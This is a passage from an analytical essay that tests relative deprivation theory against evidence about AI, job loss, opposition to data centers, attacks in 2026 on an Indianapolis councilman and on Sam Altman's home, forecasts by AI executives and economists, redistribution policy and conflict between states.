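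Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, came closer to measuring deprivation itself by using surveys that asked people to place themselves on a ten-point ladder of social position. In 15 countries in 2009, people who put themselves lower were more likely to have voted for the populist right, even with income, education and occupation held constant. The predicted probability of voting for it was about 6% at medium-high status and about 11% at medium-low status. In 10 of 12 countries, men without a college education had also fallen on the ladder relative to everyone else since about 1990.

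Gidron and Hall attribute this slide partly to the disappearance of secure, well-paid manual jobs and partly to cultural change, including the rising status of women. They expected the populist right to do best among people slightly above the bottom of the social hierarchy, who still have some status to defend, but voting patterns showed this less clearly than they had predicted. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025) also emphasizes people who have something to lose. This is close to the argument from prospect theory that the danger comes more from expecting a loss than from being poor.

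The ladder covers two of Pettigrew's three requirements for relative deprivation, a comparison and a disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether people resent their place as unfair. It also relies on self-reports. *Who is left behind*, a study of economic status loss and radical-right voting, notes that these tend to support the status explanation, while objective evidence for it is scant. Anelli and colleagues found that robots were linked to radical-right votes even after they controlled for status threat, so lost status is probably only part of the explanation.

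None of these researchers was looking for riots, so they were unlikely to find any. But a changed vote is also roughly what Gurr's model predicts when angry people have a legal way to act, whereas most farm laborers in 1830 couldn't vote.

### AI, jobs and attitudes in 2026

Evidence on AI is thinner and goes out of date quickly. Some of the clearest losses are among freelancers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. A strong record did not protect them, and some top freelancers seem to have suffered more than others. This matters for relative deprivation theory because the most successful freelancers had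 the best reason to expect their incomes to last.

Marciniak also describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled agents improved most, so AI may narrow the gaps between workers who keep their jobs. It could still widen the gap between workers and owners, since a company can respond to faster work by cutting staff. Marciniak supports this second possibility largely with predictions from economic models rather than measurements of income. In these models, automation can raise the returns to wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate. Most of the studies concern AI systems from 2022 to 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, so these studies are a poor guide to how many jobs AI is taking now.

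*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Only 14% of British respondents expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary people, while Danes were much more optimistic. In India, 27% named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade, though the Indian sample was far more educated and urban than the country's population.

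Jacobs found no detectable link between expecting AI to take one's job within ten years and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, although such a link might be expected if AI affected politics the way robots did. In Britain, where respondents were asked extra questions, people who expected to be replaced were also no more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged" or to want to dismantle political institutions. The question about dismantling institutions was the survey's closest measure of a desire for unrest.

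By contrast, people who expected AI to hurt jobs across their industry took a much darker view of its effect on politics, and in Britain they were more likely to call the system rigged. People who thought AI would replace them often didn't expect it to hurt jobs across their industry. Among those who worked mainly for purpose, company or status, about half expected it to increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the money.

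This resembles Runciman's distinction between individual and group deprivation, with the political grievance attached to the group's loss. The resemblance may be superficial, because people don't necessarily identify with their industry and the survey asked what they expected, not whether they resented it. Someone who dislikes AI may also rate it badly on both jobs and politics. The null result on voting is weak evidence that AI will be politically harmless. Anelli and colleagues measured robots' effect on votes after the robots had been in factories for years, while Jacobs mostly surveyed people who still had jobs and were predicting their own futures.

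Jacobs also asked what it would take for people to stop working. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would refuse even 120% of it. Gurr counted status and belonging among the things people feel entitled to, and a government check may not replace them. Jacobs suggests this is why welfare payments seem to have done little to reduce support for populists among people displaced by earlier technology.

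### Data centers and the attacks of April 2026

Much of the organized opposition to AI in 2026 was about data centers. On November 3, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) described complaints about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

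Some of these worries have a basis. Marciniak cites a Virginia state study that found data centers were paying their full share of electricity costs. But it also found that the new power plants and lines needed to meet future demand could help add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs. In West London, where data centers have taken up scarce grid capacity, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection.

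A voter who expects to pay more for electricity so that a distant company can profit has a grievance that fits relative deprivation theory well. Someone who just doesn't want a polluting building nearby may not be comparing themselves with anyone. The election results can't show how many voters had each motive, but all of them could oppose the projects peacefully, and doing so usually worked.

On April 6, 2026, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center in his district, woke to find that someone had fired 13 rounds into his home. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to the federal complaint, he then went to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn the building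 down and kill anyone inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

The suspect in the Altman case appeared in court on July 8, when a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details of his mental health emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The charges against him were unproven at that point.

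After an attack on a very rich man's house, investigators found writings in which the suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. The attack may therefore not have been about inequality, even though its target was rich. Extinction would take everything from everyone, including the owners of AI companies, so a person can fear it without comparing themselves with anyone better off. They may well resent the executives for gambling with other people's lives, but that resentment doesn't depend on how wealth is distributed. Stretching relative deprivation to cover every fear about the future would make this case fit, but it would also make the theory nearly impossible to refute.

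The Indianapolis note is closer to the complaints behind the November votes, but its three words don't show whether its writer was angry about electricity bills, water or something else.

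## Forecasts that AI will cause unrest and conflict

Most people who forecast unrest from AI don't refer to relative deprivation theory. They name a cause, such as lost jobs or enormous fortunes, and a result, such as "upheaval", without explaining how one would lead to the other. The theory and the studies that have tested it can help explain this.

### Who has forecast what

In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. They feared that AI could lower wages, destroy jobs and greatly widen inequality.

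In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry more about rival governments than about unrest among workers. But they list political stability among the things a state must protect, and they want governments to "combat the disruptive effects of rapid automation".

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it improves faster and covers most kinds of mental work, so a displaced paralegal can't simply move into finance. He fears that people of lower intellectual ability could become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass".

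Amodei also expects personal fortunes in the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2% of American GDP, which would be $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". But he mentions unrest only briefly, writing that people may have to face AI's other dangers in "an environment of public anger and perhaps even civil unrest".

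In April a terrorism scholar argued that AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun. This is the most detailed of the forecasts and, unusually, it uses the term "relative deprivation".

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed in July by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to Fortune's *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (2026), they named "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and large gains in living standards as an opportunity. They did not forecast unrest, so their statement supports only the economic part of the argument.

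In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Bill Gates (2026) wrote in August that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as expecting "social, political, and economic upheaval". He thinks customer support, software engineering and paralegal jobs will disappear first, and that robots will change construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because "upheaval" could mean anything from a lost election to a revolution.

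Forecasts from the heads of AI companies deserve some suspicion, because warning that AI could break society also suggests that their products are powerful. But Amodei also calls for higher taxes on people like himself, which seems unlikely to be marketing.

### Grievance with no one to blame

The terrorism scholar argues that researchers have asked how violent people might use AI but have mostly ignored how AI affects the society those people live in. The scholar sees grievances building in three areas: the economy, the power of the state (including surveillance and weak regulation), and personal life, where chatbots have harmed some users and many people are lonely.

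The economic part is closest to relative deprivation theory. Workers lose their jobs, a few companies take most of the gains, and towns near data centers bear costs while distant shareholders benefit. Replaced workers also lose standing, because a machine that can do their job makes their skill seem never to have been worth much. The scholar holds that the danger depends on how people experience a harm rather than on how severe it is. Stouffer and Gurr started from the same idea.

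The scholar offers two further ideas to explain why AI might be worse than earlier technology. The first, which the scholar calls the accountability gap, is that AI can harm people without anyone in particular seeming to have caused the harm. An algorithm that denies someone's benefits claim was designed months earlier by people who had never heard of the claimant, and when software replaces a worker, perhaps no executive ever singled that worker out.

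The second is the "tempo problem". Retraining schemes, labor laws and courts take years or decades to adapt, while AI spreads in months. In the meantime, people come to believe they have no legitimate way to get help. The scholar regards this belief as the most consistent precondition for grievance turning into violence.

The accountability gap is the weaker of the two ideas. As the scholar acknowledges, people mobilize more readily when they can identify a culprit, so harm without a culprit ought to produce less violence. The scholar answers that people will instead blame whoever or whatever visibly represents the system. That may be true, but it makes the argument compatible with almost any outcome. The gap also looks smaller in the economy than in a benefits office, because the heads of AI companies are famous and several have publicly predicted that their products will take people's jobs.

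The tempo problem is more convincing, although people still have some ways to seek redress. The Americans who voted down data centers in November 2026 had a legal remedy, and it usually worked. Displaced workers are in a harder position because a ballot measure can't easily bring back an occupation.

One objection is that hundreds of millions of people have such worries, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. The scholar replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient, and that other processes of radicalization lead a very few aggrieved people to act. This answers the objection, but a condition that hundreds of millions of people share can't be used to predict who will turn violent or when. The three areas are also so broad that almost any attacker's motive would fall into one of them. The scholar presents the framework as a set of categories,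 has not tested it, and does not claim to predict how much violence there will be.

The argument is also mainly about individuals and small groups. The riots and internal wars that Gurr wrote about require many participants, so a few more attacks by lone individuals would be poor evidence that mass unrest is coming.

### From AI to unrest in six steps

AI can cause mass unrest through relative deprivation only if it first concentrates wealth or removes jobs. People must then notice that they are worse off by comparison, judge this unfair, blame someone, and be able to organize. Finally, the state must fail to satisfy or suppress them.

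A forecaster who gives each of six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence about a 26% chance. At 90% per step, the chance is about 53%. These percentages are invented, and unrest can start in other ways, but the example shows that a sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

**Wealth and jobs.** The evidence that wealth is concentrating is better than the evidence that AI is displacing workers. Fortune (2026) cites Oxfam's estimate that billionaires' wealth rose by 16% in 2025 to a record $18.3 trillion, though AI explains only part of that. Amodei agreed in January that AI was probably not yet displacing people. The investor Vinod Khosla has predicted that it will replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. Many economists dismiss predictions on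 that scale, pointing out that a job's exposure to AI does not mean its holder is about to lose it.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has been skeptical about AI's effect on productivity, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026). Spread evenly, that would be about 1% of jobs each year, which a country might absorb without much trouble. The losses would be far more dangerous if most of them came within two or three years and fell on a few occupations.

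Gurr's patterns of deprivation help distinguish the groups that AI might anger. Displaced workers suffer decremental deprivation, which they can feel just by comparing themselves with their own past. Graduates whose expected careers vanish are closer to progressive deprivation, since their prospects improved through years of study and then collapsed just as they looked for work. People who lose nothing while others grow rich would suffer aspirational deprivation, but only if the new fortunes make them feel entitled to more.

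The evidence is best for people who expect to join the first group, since expected decline predicted willingness to use violence in the African surveys. Those findings may not apply to countries with generous unemployment benefits. The case for graduates rests on the J-curve, which has done badly in tests. An NBC poll in March 2026 put AI's net favorability at −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50, but it doesn't show that young people dislike AI because of lost careers. The case for onlookers is the weakest. A few trillionaires would raise Yitzhaki's index sharply, but most of the workers Runciman studied would not have compared themselves with people that rich.

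The African surveys also suggest that a feeling of unfair treatment matters more than being poorer. AI executives may have made that feeling more likely, because workers will find it hard to blame a layoff on bad luck when the people who profit from it predicted it. But if AI replaces the least able workers first, as Amodei fears, some may decide that the machine is better than they are. They might then feel ashamed rather than cheated, and people who feel ashamed often keep quiet.

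People who lose work to AI won't necessarily blame AI. Workers exposed to robots turned to radical-right parties, which campaign much more on immigration than on automation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls hostility to data centers largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He may be right, but many opponents of data centers complained about their electricity bills, and the Virginia study partly supports that complaint.

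For blame to lead to violence, people must also come to believe that force is justified. An Emerson College poll in December 2024 found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, at least somewhat acceptable. However, approving of a killing in a poll does not mean someone would take part in one, and Thompson's death had nothing to do with AI.

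The ability of displaced workers to organize may be the best reason to think AI could be more destabilizing than robots were. Robots mostly replaced manual workers, while the forecasts for AI concern young lawyers, programmers and consultants, who tend to write well and know people with influence. Gurr expected the worst violence when both ordinary people and part of the elite are deprived. However, freelancers and office workers who lose their jobs one at a time have no factory floor where they can meet. Jacobs also found that Britons who expected AI to replace them were no more eager than others to dismantle political institutions.

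### Redistribution as a remedy

The last step depends on what governments do. Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and safety-net programs that respond quickly to job losses (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). It also suggested taxes on automated labor and a four-day week (Axios, *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, 2026). Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income".

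These remedies suit different kinds of deprivation. Suppose a translator's pay falls from $80,000 to $50,000. A basic income of $12,000 would leave them $18,000 short of what they used to earn, or $68,000 short if they lost all their work. The payment might keep them out of poverty but do little about decremental deprivation. Wage insurance, which Amodei also recommends, fits better because it compensates people for having to take a lower-paid job. A tax on billionaires would shrink Yitzhaki's index at once, but the translator would notice only if the money reached them.

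Money may not be enough. Amodei thinks that people's need for meaning and purpose is ultimately more important than their need for income, and that policy can only give society time to deal with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Gates would keep some jobs "Human Reserved", including caregiving and jobs whose holders are unlikely to find other work. This would protect workers' position as well as their pay. But a job that exists only because the law forbids machines to do it might soon lose much of its status.

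Discontent could also fade with time, if Gurr was right that people eventually lower their expectations to what they can get. A child who grows up with capable AI may never expect a career in law and so won't miss one. Adults may have to adjust repeatedly, because AI keeps improving. A programmer who has just got used to earning less may lose the new job too, and would then again have less than they expected. Adjustment therefore makes lasting unrest less likely, but a decade of unrest is still possible.

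### Why people might be angry and not revolt

Amodei also argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, which is in tension with his warning about unrest. A strike works because the employer loses output, and if AI produces the output, the strikers have little to withhold. People could then have a much stronger grievance but much less power to act on it. Many of them might stay at home rather than protest, as Sakstrup and Bartusevičius would expect.

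Governments would also find it easier to stop those who did act. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans might object to. Such objections have decided revolutions, as in 1917, when the Tsar fell after soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had been sent to disperse. There is already direct evidence that surveillance can suppress unrest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

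Weak bargaining power doesn't always keep people from rioting. English farm laborers rioted even though threshing machines had made many of them unnecessary in winter, but they couldn't defeat the army. If AI also makes many workers unnecessary, the greatest danger of unrest may come early, after many people have lost work but before governments can replace their soldiers and police with machines. After that, an observer could infer very little about how angry people were from the absence of riots.

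### Conflict between states

Relative deprivation is a theory about people, so forecasts of conflict between countries need separate treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI chips may come to determine national power, since enough AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce. A government that sees a rival nearing a decisive lead might sabotage the rival's AI projects or even attack its data centers. They compare this with the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. A government acting out of fear could attack a rival even if it thought the rival's success was entirely deserved, so this forecast doesn't depend on relative deprivation theory being right.

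Domestic unrest could also lead to conflict abroad. Leaders who face unrest might start a conflict to unite the country behind them, which political scientists call diversionary war. The standard example is Argentina's military government, which was unpopular and facing an economic crisis when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. But in *The Limits of Diversion*, Taylor Fravel (2010) examined that invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should have explained both easily, and concluded that the disputes themselves explained them better.

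Statistical studies of diversionary war have given mixed results. Chiozza and Goemans's *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) found that leaders become less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rises. Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) found that China's leaders often compromised in border disputes when they faced unrest at home, because they wanted their neighbors' cooperation.

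Unrest could also spread through migration or the collapse of a state. *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (Salehyan and Gleditsch, 2006) found that countries receiving refugees from their neighbors had a higher risk of civil conflict, although the great majority of refugees never take part in violence. AI might set this off by wiping out the export income of a country that depends on call centers or outsourced programming. But it would first have to cause a collapse there, so this forecast is open to every doubt about the six steps, as well as doubt about whether the unrest would spread.

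Resentment between countries that gain from AI and countries that don't sounds the most like relative deprivation, but it is also where the theory is hardest to apply, because only people can feel cheated. Citizens of a country that doesn't gain may compare themselves with their neighbors instead of with Americans, and even if they do feel cheated, they rarely decide whether to go to war.

In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Jonathan Renshon tested a similar idea without attributing feelings to states. He used the diplomats that countries send each other to measure a state's standing, and compared it with the state's material power. States with less recognition than their power would suggest were more likely to start military disputes and wars. AI could create such a status deficit by making a state powerful faster than other governments were willing to acknowledge. Countries that fell behind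 would be less likely to have one, because their power would probably shrink before their standing did.
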